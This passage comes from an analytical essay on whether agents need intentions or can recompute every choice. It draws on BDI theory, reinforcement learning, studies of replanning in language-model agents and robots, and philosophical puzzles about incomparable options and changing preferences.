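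Rao and Georgeff (1991) made an early attempt to connect these designs with decision theory. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, they translated decision trees, which lay out possible choices and outcomes, into the formal language of BDI agents. The calculation on the tree then determined which intentions the agent formed.

Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, compared intentions with policies directly. They use "intention" for a state that the agent has committed to bringing about, and "i-plan" for the sequence of actions meant to achieve it. They argue that if a BDI agent chooses both its goals and its means optimally, its best i-plan from any state will contain the same actions as an optimal policy. The two may differ where options are equally good, so Simari and Parsons assume that both methods consider such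 options in the same order. They also point out that an agent with an optimal policy does not need to build intentions from it, because it can carry out the policy itself.

The proof is convincing when the outcome of every action is certain. Simari and Parsons extend the result to uncertain outcomes, but in the road example the best fixed plan takes the side road, while the optimal policy takes the main road whenever it is clear. The extension therefore holds only if the value of a plan includes the chance to change it on the way, and an agent that evaluates its plans like this is not treating them as fixed.

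One can also translate a BDI agent into a policy by listing what the agent would do in every possible state. This is only of theoretical interest, since it would take at least as much computation as finding an optimal policy directly.

The comparison between the two approaches in practice depends on the size of the problem. In their 2004 experiments, Simari and Parsons used the same simplified Tileworld as Schut and Wooldridge, where an agent scores by reaching holes. The agent can be on any square, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so a grid of $n$ by $n$ squares has $n^2 \times 2^{n^2}$ states. That is about a million for a 4 by 4 grid and about $10^{16}$ for a 7 by 7 grid. They could not solve the larger grid exactly, so they used approximations, such as a policy based on only the three nearest holes.

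On the 7 by 7 grid, the best approximate policy reached a larger share of the holes than the BDI agent, even when the BDI agent could replan instantly. Simari and Parsons liken this to comparing a complete branching plan with an agent that switches freely between unbranched plans. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did better, especially when the world changed slowly.

The second result mainly shows that a crude approximation to the best policy can do worse than a good rule of thumb. It is weak evidence for commitment because the agents did not have the same information. The BDI agent could see the whole grid, while one of the two policies it beat could see only three squares in each direction and the other tracked only three holes. A recomputing agent also doesn't need a policy for all $10^{16}$ states, because it only has to work out what to do from its current state.

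Some designs combine the two approaches. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) describes an agent that computes policies as it goes and stores them for reuse, to save time and computation. If computing policies took no time or resources and the results were accurate, the agent would have no reason to store them.

A recomputing agent can still have intentions in a weaker sense. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a measure of intentional behaviour to help decide who is responsible when an autonomous system causes harm. It compares how likely an outcome was under the agent's policy with how likely it could have been under other policies. An agent that recalculates every second could get the highest score for steering towards a pedestrian. The measure detects what an agent is aiming at, and an agent can aim at something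 without any commitment about the future, as Bratman's missile player does.

### Does planning as simulation remove intentions?

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, by David Barack and Daniel Burnston, uses reinforcement learning to argue that Bratman misdescribed how planning works, not only that some agents can do without intentions. In reinforcement learning, an agent compares the outcome it expected from an action with what happens, and uses the difference to update its estimate of how good the action was. Some agents also learn how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. They can then simulate a series of actions and add up the expected rewards before acting.

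The simulation gives a value to the whole series, ends and means together. An example in the philosopher John Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* supports this approach. Someone plans to eat a dill pickle and then ice cream. The plan achieves the goal of eating ice cream, but the ice cream is much less enjoyable after the pickle. If the value of a goal depends so much on how one reaches it, Pollock asks, why not evaluate plans directly and leave goals out?

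Much of the role Bratman gives intentions comes after planning, when the agent treats the question as settled. This is so even if Barack and Burnston are right that intentions don't come before planning. After a simulation, the agent can discard the result, as in model predictive control, or store it and stop deliberating. An agent that stores the result and stops deliberating has an intention, even though a simulation produced it.

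An experimenter could distinguish these two possibilities with the multi-stage tasks that Barack and Burnston cite. After the participant made the first choice, the experimenter would announce a slightly higher reward for a later option that the participant had planned to reject. An agent that discards its plans would switch as soon as that option became better, while an agent that keeps them would often follow its original plan until the difference was large.

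Their account may also reintroduce intentions through what reinforcement-learning researchers call "options". An option combines many small actions into one unit, so that an agent can simulate getting a drink without treating every arm movement as a separate choice. If the agent always finishes an option once it starts, it doesn't reconsider whether to get a drink along the way, and the option works like a short-lived intention. An agent that can interrupt the option at any point has made no such commitment. If computation is free and accurate, being able to interrupt can't lower the agent's expected reward, because it can always choose to continue.

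In *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, Grünbaum (2026) objects that reinforcement learning leaves out something intentions do for people. In his example, an agent has to do a burdensome task before Friday and could put it off on any day from Monday to Thursday. The longer she waits, the greater the risk that something will prevent her from doing it. People can plan to do such a task early in the week and then do it. Grünbaum argues that reinforcement learning can't explain this because it treats every decision as a decision about the present moment and uses memory only as a source of information.

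He considers three replies and finds none satisfactory. The first is that doing the task early shows it wasn't really burdensome. The second is that the agent calculates that delay is too risky and adopts a general policy against it. The third is that she simulates the task in advance and links its steps into a single unit.

But the reply about risk works well for an agent with stable preferences. Suppose a task is worth 10, minus 4 for the effort on whatever day the agent does it, and each day's delay brings a 10% chance that the task becomes impossible. Doing it on Monday is worth 6, and leaving it until Tuesday is worth $0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, so an agent that considers only what to do now will do it on Monday. The agent will delay if its preferences change with the date, so that effort always seems greater on the day itself, say 5 instead of 4. Doing the task on Monday then seems worth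 5, and waiting still seems worth 5.4. Grünbaum may well be right about people, who often have such preferences, but his example doesn't show that every recomputing agent needs intentions.

Junker (2026), in *Beyond Deliberation*, suggests a compromise in which learned values guide most choices, but a standing intention removes options inconsistent with it before the agent evaluates them. He points out that values alone could not do this, because the agent might value an excluded option highly. Excluding such an option is a drawback for an agent that can deliberate freely, unless considering it would lead to a worse choice because one of the five conditions fails.

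A designer could also build such persistence into the calculation itself. Suppose the driver's state includes a record that she decided on the main road, and her rewards include a penalty of 3 for departing from that decision. If the main road is blocked, she still switches, since the side road is worth $8 - 3 = 5$ and the main road nothing. But if the main road is clear and the side road is worth 11, she stays on the main road, because 10 is more than $11 - 3 = 8$. Without the penalty she would have switched. She solves Bellman's equation at every step, but she is not a recomputing agent, because having made the earlier decision affects what she chooses now. Her intention is still present, represented in the state and rewards of the reinforcement learning problem.

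## How repeated replanning goes wrong in language-model agents and robots

Recomputing every choice does as well as keeping a plan only if the agent calculates accurately and its state includes everything relevant. Language-model agents and robots often meet neither condition, so frequent replanning can make them do worse even if it takes no time or computing power.

### Wavering between two goals

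Suppose an agent stands halfway between two equally good goals, each five steps away, and needs to reach only one. If it picks one and keeps to it, it arrives in five steps. Now suppose it chooses again before every step, using unreliable estimates of the distances. Once it has left the starting point, it heads for the nearer goal 60% of the time and turns back 40% of the time. It then needs about 14.6 steps on average.

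To see why, let $h_k$ be the average number of steps the agent takes to get from $k$ steps away from the start to $k+1$ steps away. Its first step always takes it away from the start, so $h_0 = 1$. After that, it moves outwards with probability $p$. Otherwise it slips back a step and has to make up the lost ground before it can try again, so

$$h_k = 1 + (1-p)(h_{k-1} + h_k), \quad \text{which gives} \quad h_k = \frac{1 + (1-p)\,h_{k-1}}{p}.$$

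The sum of $h_0$ to $h_4$ is the length of the whole journey:

| How often the agent heads for the nearer goal | Average steps to reach a goal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25 |
| 60% | 14.6 |
| 80% | 7.4 |
| 90% | 6.0 |
| 100% | 5 |

An agent that reasons exactly would not waver between two goals that are each five steps away. After its first step, one goal is four steps away and the other is six, so it can recompute at every step and still arrive in five. The wavering agent wavers because its reasoning is inaccurate, and keeping to its first choice is one way to compensate.

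When deliberation takes little compute, another option is to deliberate more. If its errors are independent, an agent that makes 25 estimates before each step and follows the majority would head for the nearer goal about 85% of the time and arrive in about 6.7 steps. But repetition doesn't help if the same error recurs whenever the agent is in the same place. An agent that always misjudges the distances when it is one step from the start will go back and forth forever unless it stores a choice and sticks to it.

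The agent could also remember its earlier estimates and combine them with the new one. The earlier estimates would then count only as evidence. If the agent learned that it had based them on the wrong map, it would ignore them, whether or not it had "decided" anything.

If one goal in this example were much better than the other, keeping to an unreliable first choice might commit the agent to the worse one. The agent would then need a way to tell a real improvement from another error. For example, it could switch only when the estimated gain is larger than its usual errors.

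Tewari concludes that when replanning is free, the only possible reason to keep a plan is the harm that changing it would do to those who rely on it. This conclusion doesn't cover wavering between plans, because his main model assumes that a new plan is the best one available.

### How often should a language model plan?

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this problem in language-model agents. They define the *planning advantage* as the average improvement an agent can expect from replacing its current plan:

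$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\left[\,V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\,\right].$$

Here $c_t$ is the information the agent has at step $t$, including its recent history. $p_{t-1}$ is its existing plan, and $p_t$ is a new plan it might write. $V$ is the reward the agent can expect from then on if it follows a given plan. The average is over the plans the model might produce, so the advantage is negative if new plans would be worse on average than the existing one.

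The agent should replan when this advantage is greater than the cost, which has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}.$$

The first part is the computation needed to write the plan, which grows with its length in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The second is delay. The third is the harm from erratic behaviour, such as switching between subgoals, which Paglieri and colleagues write as

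$$C_{\text{noise}} = k_{\text{noise}} \cdot f_p \cdot (1 - \bar{Q}_p),$$

where $k_{\text{noise}}$ is a constant, $f_p$ is how often the agent plans and $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans. If every plan is perfect, the last factor is zero and frequent planning does no harm. They did not measure this third cost directly. It may also overlap with the planning advantage, because a plan that leads the agent astray already has a lower value of $V$.

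The experiments used two game-like environments. One was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as crafting tools. The other was a search through a network of points, in which the agent had to reach a target but could see only nearby connections. Both environments pause while the agent thinks, and the scores don't penalize computation. If more frequent planning lowers a score, it must do so by changing the agent's actions.

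They tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from late 2024, without any further training. They told it to write a plan every $k$ steps, with $k$ set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to choose its actions from the latest plan in between. Another version never planned. Each setting had 100 runs. In Crafter, the results included these:

| How often the agent planned | Average reward | Average tokens written |
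|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps improved on never planning by 0.036. Planning every step used more than three times as many tokens and lost most of that improvement.

Planning at intermediate frequencies also worked best in the network search, where Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent returned to the point it had left two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most, as one would expect if it was wavering, and it reached the target less often than agents that planned less frequently. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot, so making a plan and following it for a while seems to have reduced backtracking.

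Paglieri and colleagues mention two other possible explanations. One is "overthinking", where a model does worse because it reasons too much. The other is long inputs, which can distract a model from what matters. Long inputs seem the less likely cause here, because each new plan replaced the previous one in the agent's input and the history never went back more than 16 observations. Overthinking is harder to rule out, but one could test for it by having the model write a plan at every step and deleting three out of every four plans before it chose its action. The model would do as much planning but change its plan less often. If its score recovered, the problem would be changing plans rather than overthinking.

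Results from the other models tested are inconclusive. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, also did much worse in Crafter when it planned every step, but partly because it mixed up the markers for a written plan with those for its built-in reasoning.

Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work either, because it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8B model to decide when to plan. They first trained it to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then used reinforcement learning. It reached an average reward of 0.387 and wrote only about 1,700 tokens per game. A version trained in the same two stages with all plans removed reached 0.298. Without the imitation stage, learning to plan hurt performance, with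 the planning version scoring 0.210 and the version without plans 0.274.

As training went on, the agent wrote shorter plans and kept them for longer. Another language model, acting as judge, found that the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as meeting a monster, up from 16% and 35% before reinforcement learning. The trained agent therefore tends to keep its plans, though imperfectly. Its high score shows that plans were useful to it. But Paglieri and colleagues did not train a version that planned at every step, so the score doesn't show whether keeping plans was better than rewriting them.

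### Replanning when something new turns up

The agent in the wavering example learns nothing new between choices, but exploring agents learn as they go and also have to decide how far ahead to plan on the basis of guesses.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, compared two ways for an agent to plan with incomplete information. A *conservative* agent plans only as far as it can see, for example to the next unexplored room, and then extends its plan. An *aggressive* agent guesses whatever it doesn't know, plans all the way to the goal and replans only when an action fails. They tested both on 100 problems in which the agent had to fetch a coin from a named room, one of nine, without knowing how the rooms were connected. In some runs the aggressive agent also received statistics about the layouts, such as one room being directly west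 of another 83% of the time.

They used three models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. When the models wrote their plans directly as lists of actions, the averages across the three were:

| Strategy | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, without statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |
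| Aggressive, then conservative after failures, with statistics | 1.1 | 2.9 |

All these agents solved 99% or 100% of the problems. The conservative agents planned more often without any loss of success, which differs from what Paglieri and colleagues found. One reason may be that these models are newer. Another may be that the shortest route to the coin averaged only about three moves, which gave the agents few chances to change course. The conservative agents also planned a route to a subgoal and followed it instead of choosing afresh at every move.

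Long plans saved calls to the model mainly when the agent had good information about what it couldn't see. But only the aggressive agents received the statistics, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the information from the value of committing to a long plan. Huang and colleagues did not test an agent that used the same statistics to choose which room to explore next without committing to anything further.

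*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* looks at what happens when an agent replans after a failure. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the opening hours of a shop's nearest branch. The agent, mainly GPT-5 nano, first listed subgoals and then tried to achieve each one by clicking, typing and following links. If it repeatedly failed at a subgoal, it could replan once, either continuing from the last success or starting again.

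The revised plans were less like the plans people had written for the same tasks. For plans in ordinary language, the share of steps that matched some step in the human plan fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. Yet the agents completed more subgoals and tasks after replanning. The new plans took account of what the agents had found on the websites, so they could be more useful despite being less similar to the human plans. Some of the improvement may also have come from simply having a second attempt.

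For plans in a formal planning language, the share of human steps that were missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The plans may not have gotten worse, because an agent that chose to continue from its last success was instructed to list only the remaining steps. A good revised plan would then leave out the steps the agent had already completed.

Many of these agents got stuck, which is the opposite problem to wavering. About 34% of their actions changed nothing on the page, and in 10% of failures the agent had repeated the same action more than three times. Replanning can help a stuck agent. But even with plans written by people, GPT-5 nano completed only 36% of the tasks, so carrying out the steps was much of the difficulty.

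Frequent replanning can be wasteful without clearly lowering performance. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent replanned when its partner behaved unexpectedly. Agents that used simpler triggers, such as replanning every ten steps, earned similar rewards but made far more plans.

### Robots that mix two ways of doing a task

Robots provide more direct evidence of how choosing afresh can go wrong. Many robots learn by imitating human demonstrations and use *action chunking*. The robot's policy predicts a series of movements from one look at the scene. The robot carries out the first few without looking again, and then the policy predicts a new series. According to the survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), replanning after every small movement can make a robot hesitant, but a long series makes it slow to react to unexpected events.

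Researchers usually find that robots do best when they carry out a moderate number of movements before looking again. The harm from too few movements is harder to explain than the harm from too many, since a robot that looks more often has more information. The time the policy takes to compute can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears in simulations that wait for it to finish.

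Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue that repeated replanning goes wrong mainly because the robots have short memories. Many policies use only the latest one or two camera frames, whereas the people they imitate remember what they have been doing. In one simulated task, a robot had to complete any four of several kitchen jobs, and the demonstrations showed the jobs in different orders. When the robot was close to both a light switch and a knob, moving towards either would fit some of the demonstrations. It approached the switch, suddenly turned towards the knob and collided with something. In another task, a robot kept lining up a table leg without ever inserting it, because its two frames did not show how long it had been doing so.

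Each movement was reasonable on its own, but the robot failed because it mixed parts of different methods for the task. If it had made more movements before choosing again, it would have stayed with one method long enough to make progress.

Zeng and colleagues tested this explanation on four simulated tasks. Their policies predicted 15 movements at a time, and the robot carried out between 1 and 15 of them before looking again. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best with an intermediate number. The researchers then replaced the people with automated demonstrators whose movements depended only on what the policy could observe. Policies trained on these demonstrations did best when the robot looked again after every movement. When the researchers gave the automated demonstrator on the table-leg task hidden habits, such as pauses of varying length, an intermediate number was best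 again.

A rival explanation is compounding errors. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger one. According to *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026), earlier work by Zhang and colleagues provides theory and evidence that action chunking limits this problem.

Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce compounding errors on the table-leg task by using more demonstrations and, separately, by adding corrections for the robot's own failures. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that imitated a demonstrator without hidden habits did best when the robot carried out four movements at a time. With 200 or more, neither further demonstrations nor corrections changed the best number of movements much. So compounding errors seem to matter most when training data are scarce, at least on this task.

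If short memory is the cause, a longer memory should allow the robot to replan more often. On the table-leg task with 200 human demonstrations, the best number of movements before replanning fell from 6 to 1 or 2 when the policy could use 16 or 20 frames instead of 2. With 1,000 demonstrations from the automated demonstrator with hidden habits, the best policies used 12 to 20 frames and carried out fewer than four movements at a time. They succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy, which carried out six movements at a time.

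The policies needed a lot of data to learn to use the longer memory. With only 200 of these automated demonstrations, the policies with long memories still did worse when they replanned very often. But the researchers also found the shift in two tasks with real robots, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag. Increasing the memory from 2 frames to 8 reduced the best number of movements before replanning from 8 to 2, though with only 20 trials per setting.

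A robot with a longer memory can choose afresh each time and still work out from its recent movements which way of doing the task it has been following. Its persistence may not depend on imitating people who had intentions and kept to them. The automated demonstrators without hidden habits chose each movement from the current scene and the one just before it, with no stored decision, and the policies that imitated them did best when they replanned at every step.

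Some designs vary how many movements the robot commits to before it looks again. The robot in *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) carries out fewer while grasping or placing an object, when quick reactions matter more. Very frequent replanning could make even a robot with perfect memory jerky. As *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out, replanning more often creates more transitions between series of movements that the policy generated independently.

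### When the evidence behind a decision is lost

A language-model agent can lose information in a similar way, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and an agent that writes software for many hours may produce more than that. Suppose the agent tests two libraries on the first day and chooses library B because library A, though faster, corrupts some dates. By the second day, the test results are no longer in its input. It compares the libraries again, sees only that A is faster, and starts to switch, even though its reasoning may be flawless given what it can see.

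Developers often have coding agents keep a written plan and progress notes in a file, which the agent reads when it resumes work. An agent that chose library B because library A corrupts dates could record either the decision ("use library B") or the evidence ("library A corrupts dates"). If it later follows the recorded decision without reopening the question, it has an intention. An agent that recomputes its choice could use the evidence to choose B again, and could switch to A if someone fixed the fault.

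A decision takes less space to store than the reasons for it. If an agent chose B after weighing forty test results, keeping all forty available may be impractical. But an agent that stores only the decision can't easily tell when the reasons for it no longer hold.

*Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) provides some evidence that notes help agents when users change their minds partway through a task. In 120 runs with GPT-5, agents that continued with the whole message history passed 11% of the time, the same as agents that started again. When Chowdhury kept the work already done but replaced the history with a summary of what was done and what remained, the pass rate rose to 52%.

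The agents with the whole history had more information, so lost information can't explain this difference. The summary probably helped by removing outdated or distracting material. It may also have been better than the notes an agent would write for itself, because each task's goal was a checklist that the environment could verify automatically.

Chowdhury also shows why an agent should record what each result depends on. Suppose an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating, and the user now asks for somewhere near the airport. The rating requirement hasn't changed, so an agent that checks only that step's requirement may keep the old result, even though it came from hotels in the previous location. Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule that considers only a step's own requirement can always avoid outdated results without also throwing away useful work.

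In an artificial test of this problem, GPT-4o decided step by step what to keep. It achieved only 28% of the possible savings and reused 30 outdated results. Chowdhury then asked it only what kind of change the user had made, and had an ordinary program work out which results the change affected. With GPT-4o and two other models, this method achieved all the possible savings and reused no outdated results. The program could do this only because it had a record of which requirement each step depended on.

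Notes can also go out of date. In some of Huang and colleagues' coin problems, the model kept a formal description of its surroundings, which a separate planning program used to find a route. The conservative agent based on DeepSeek-Flash often did not update its own location in the description, which caused about 96% of its failed attempts. An agent that relies on its notes more than on what it currently observes may keep following a plan that no longer makes sense.

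### Do stronger models have less need to keep their plans?

If an agent keeps its plan only to protect itself from its own errors, it should have less reason to do so as it becomes more accurate. In the wavering example, raising the agent's accuracy from 60% to 90% removes about nine-tenths of the extra steps.

Even high accuracy may not be enough on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and each time the agent reconsiders, it has a 1% chance of wrongly abandoning a good approach that it can't return to. If it reconsiders at every step, it has only a 37% chance of avoiding this mistake ($0.99^{100}$). If it reconsiders every ten steps, the chance is about 90%. An agent that replans more often therefore needs each new plan to be more reliable.

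Tewari describes a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues in which travel-planning agents had to revise an itinerary after disruptions, such as a booking that was no longer available. The results fit the idea that better planners gain less from keeping old plans. Repairing the old plan did at least as well as replanning from scratch in every setting except one, where the strongest model faced several disruptions at once and succeeded more often by replanning. When that model faced a single disruption, both methods succeeded equally often, but repair changed much less of the itinerary. For a strong model, then, the main reason to repair a plan may be that other people rely on it.

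By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in Paglieri and colleagues' network search when it wrote no plan or wrote one only at the start, and planning more often made it do worse. They suggest that the task was too easy for a stronger model to need written plans. If so, replanning could help it little but still introduce errors. Their trained agent also kept most of its score when they penalised it for writing plans, perhaps because it had learned to choose good actions without them. A stronger model may therefore need fewer written plans but be no better at coping with constant replanning.

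None of these studies compares several generations of models on the same long task while varying how often they replan. Such a comparison would have to give every agent the same record of earlier evidence, so that differences in memory didn't affect the results. If the best interval between plans shrank towards a single step as the models became more accurate, that would suggest keeping a plan had mainly protected them from their own errors.

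Better reasoning alone won't recover lost information, such as the result of the failed test on library A. A larger memory would help, but Chowdhury's results with GPT-5 suggest that a model may do badly even with its whole history available. It also has to find the relevant parts and ignore outdated ones. An agent that could do this reliably would find the failed test in its history and stay with library B, even without a note to do so.

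## Ties, changing preferences and plans that pay only if they are kept

An agent that remembers everything and reasons without error can still end up worse off by its own standards if it makes a fresh choice at every step. This can happen when it can't compare its options, when its preferences change, or when a reward depends on it later doing something that it will have no reason to do by then.

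### Ties and incomparable options

Ties between equally good options are mostly harmless. In *Minimalism about Intention*, Tenenbaum describes a driver who decides in advance to turn left at a fork, although the right branch would be just as good. When he gets there he turns right, either because he has forgotten his decision or because he drops it for no particular reason, and he loses nothing by it. Tenenbaum argues that there was still a point in making the decision, even though the driver could drop it so freely. People usually carry out their decisions, so this one could have spared him from deciding at the fork with impatient drivers behind him. It doesn't follow that he is irrational if he turns right after all.

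An agent can get stuck if a tie keeps coming up, like the agent that never sets off because waiting one more step is always as good as leaving. Even a slight preference for arriving sooner would get that agent moving.

Incomparable options are harder to deal with. Neither option is better, but they are not equally good, so a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, someone is torn between a large gift to charity and an expensive family reunion, and may be just as torn after the travel agent takes 20% off the reunion.

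His main example is Larry, who can become either a professional footballer or a stay-at-home father and can't compare the two lives. For football he needs a ball and net, which cost $200, and for fatherhood he needs an instructional DVD, which costs the same. Larry decides on football and buys the ball and net. The next day he changes his mind, tells the manager of Barcelona that he no longer wants to be in the team, and becomes a stay-at-home father.

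A difference of $200 is too small to make either life better than the other, so Larry could reasonably have chosen either one on each day. But he has now spent $400 on a life he could have had for $200. If he gives away his latest purchase whenever he changes his mind, ten more changes will cost him another $2,000 and leave him with the same two options.

A recomputing agent is especially likely to behave like this. If it picks at random each day because neither option is better, it will switch on about half the days, at an average cost of $100 a day. Bellman's equation doesn't solve this problem, because it applies only when the value of each outcome is a single number.

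Philosophers disagree about whether Larry has done anything irrational. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, denies that deciding to play football gives Larry a reason to play. He holds that rationality requires people to act on their intentions unless they repudiate them, which they may do without any reason. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, discusses a later version, in which someone who has formed an intention must either still have it later or reconsider the question, unless she comes to believe that she has already done the thing or can't do it. This version makes it irrational only to let the intention lapse without thinking about it, so an agent that constantly reconsiders everything could never violate the requirement.

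Altner thinks Broome's requirement permits too much. He borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a student in occupied France, whom Altner calls Paula, must choose between joining the Free French and looking after her elderly mother. In the morning she decides to join. By evening she feels such regret about her mother that she reconsiders and decides to stay. The next morning she feels that she is betraying her political ideals, and reconsiders again. She could go on like this until she can no longer do either, while meeting Broome's requirement at every step.

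Tenenbaum concludes the opposite, that there is no special requirement to keep intentions. He asks us to look back on Larry's life many years later. Larry has been a happy father, as he expected, and his life has gone no worse than it would have in football, so it is hard to see what mistake he made.

In another version of Tenenbaum's story, Larry gets a call and thinks his manager is dropping him from the squad, so he gives up on football. He then learns that the caller was his cousin, talking about ear drops, and immediately decides to become a father. Larry was right to give up his first intention when he thought he had lost his place, and nothing requires him to form it again. So if he seems as foolish as in the first version, it can't be because he dropped an intention he should have kept.

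Tenenbaum suspects that we call Larry irrational because we imagine him continuing to switch. Accepting every drink at a party would be disastrous, but it doesn't follow that one should refuse each of them. Likewise, Larry shouldn't switch so often that he becomes poor, because he needs money for almost anything he might want. This reason doesn't depend on any rule about intentions.

This is a good defence of a man who changes his mind once, but a weaker one of an agent whose way of choosing produces the whole series of switches. At each switch, the agent cannot recover the money it has already lost, and another $200 is too little to affect which of two lives it chooses. It would stop only when it had become so poor that $200 mattered a great deal.

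Larry can stop switching sooner if he looks ahead. Suppose he must settle on a career by Friday, only his final career matters, and he knows he will pick at random on Friday. On Thursday he is a footballer. If he stays one, he has an even chance of paying $200 on Friday to become a father, so he can expect to pay $100. If he switches on Thursday, he pays $200 that day and has an even chance of paying another $200 on Friday to switch back, so he can expect to pay $300 for the same chances of each career. He therefore shouldn't switch on Thursday or, by the same reasoning, on any earlier day, which means he can lose at most $200.

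This argument works only if there is a last day. Without one, an agent that expects to stay put tomorrow is in effect choosing between whole lives today, and it can't compare those lives.

### Is it enough to remember one's choices?

Bradley's *Pick the sugar* uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. They could do this by consulting their past choices. Larry, for example, could adopt the rule that when he can't rank his remaining options, he won't take one that is worse than something he turned down earlier. On the second day, fatherhood would leave him $400 poorer. That is worse than fatherhood for $200, which he turned down on the first day, so he stays with football. If Barcelona withdraws its offer, he can rank his remaining options, so the rule doesn't stop him from buying the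 DVD.

The same rule would help Paula if every lost day matters. She turned down looking after her mother from this morning, and looking after her from this evening is slightly worse, so she joins the Free French.

To follow this rule, an agent needs a record of its earlier options and of what it has spent since. The record isn't enough, because Larry might remember that he chose football and still pick at random. But if he has the record and follows the rule, he doesn't need an intention. He can reconsider every second and will get the same answer each time. If the shop offers him a full refund on the ball and net, the rule lets him switch, whereas someone who had settled on football would not normally reconsider his career because of a refund.

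However, an agent with this rule is not strictly a recomputing agent. Larry's earlier refusal of the cheaper version of fatherhood affects what he does, even though it doesn't change what either life will now be like or cost. So incomparable options give an agent a reason to let its past choices count, but not necessarily a reason to stop reconsidering.

Altner's own proposal is closer to an intention. He holds that people should reconsider when, and only when, they learn something that would have changed their overall assessment when they first deliberated. Paula knew from the start that she would be leaving her mother behind, so her regret is no reason to reconsider, but a sudden decline in her mother's health would be. Altner contrasts this with the philosopher Luca Ferrero's proposal that people should reconsider if deliberating now would lead to a different decision. That doesn't help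 Paula, because her options are incomparable and she might decide differently every time.

A designer could also avoid the problem by giving the system complete preferences. If the system values fatherhood just $300 more than football, it will become a father and remain one. The figure may be arbitrary, but it must stay the same. A fixed figure settles the matter in advance, as an intention would have done.

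### Preferences that change with time

Some agents can compare all their options but rank them differently on different days. Imagine an agent that values an amount of money by the formula

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{amount}}{1 + \text{days of delay}}.$$

It can have either 50 on day 10 or 90 on day 11. Its preference depends on when it compares them:

| Day of the comparison | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 90 on day 11 |
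|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| 9 | 25 | 30 |
| 10 | 50 | 45 |

The agent prefers the 90 until late on day 9, then reverses its preference. It has learned nothing new about either amount.

Impatience alone doesn't cause this. Under *exponential* discounting, an agent multiplies the value of a reward by the same factor for each day of delay, so, as Cheung (2024) explains, its preferences don't change merely because time passes. If the factor is 0.9, the agent always prefers the 90, because the extra day reduces it only to 81. If the factor is 0.5, the extra day reduces it to 45, so the agent always prefers the 50. The agent in the table uses *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a day's delay matters much more when the reward is near.

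On day 0 the agent would like to wait for the 90. What it does depends on how it treats its later preferences. A *naive* chooser doesn't foresee the change, so it plans to wait and then takes the 50. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want on day 10 and plans around that. If someone offers to lock the 50 away, it will pay them to do so. Even with a fee of 35, it would receive 55 on day 11, and on day 0 it values that at 4.6, slightly more than it values the 50 it would otherwise take. If nobody makes that offer, it ends up with the 50, like the naive chooser. A *resolute* chooser waits because that was its plan, and it gets the 90 without paying a fee.

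The resolute chooser does best by the standards of days 0 to 9, but on day 10 it acts against its present preference. Whether that is wise may depend on why the preference changed. Krügel and Uhl (2023) distinguish preferences that change merely because time passes from those that change with a person's bodily state or surroundings. They argue that the two kinds of change have very different implications for which preference is rational, although they are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who plans to skip lunch and then eats it may have given in to temptation, or may have found out how hungry she is.

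An agent that loses something by deliberating can be protected from acting on the reversal. On day 10, the 50 is worth only 5 more than waiting, so if the agent would lose more than 5 by reopening the question, it would do better to keep its plan, even by that day's preferences. An agent that loses nothing by reconsidering doesn't have this protection. Frequent reconsideration also makes the agent more likely to notice the temptation. An agent that reviews its plans on days 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 will wait for the 90 without finding out that it would briefly have preferred the 50, while an agent that recomputes every second will find out and take the 50.

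On the other hand, an agent that can think freely can also consider the longer run. The blog post *resolutions and rational bootstrapping* (2009) mentions what the psychologist George Ainslie called "private side bets", in which a person stakes a whole series of choices on the present one. If the same choice comes up every ten days and the agent expects to choose each time as it does now, it can compare four 50s with four 90s. On day 10 these are worth

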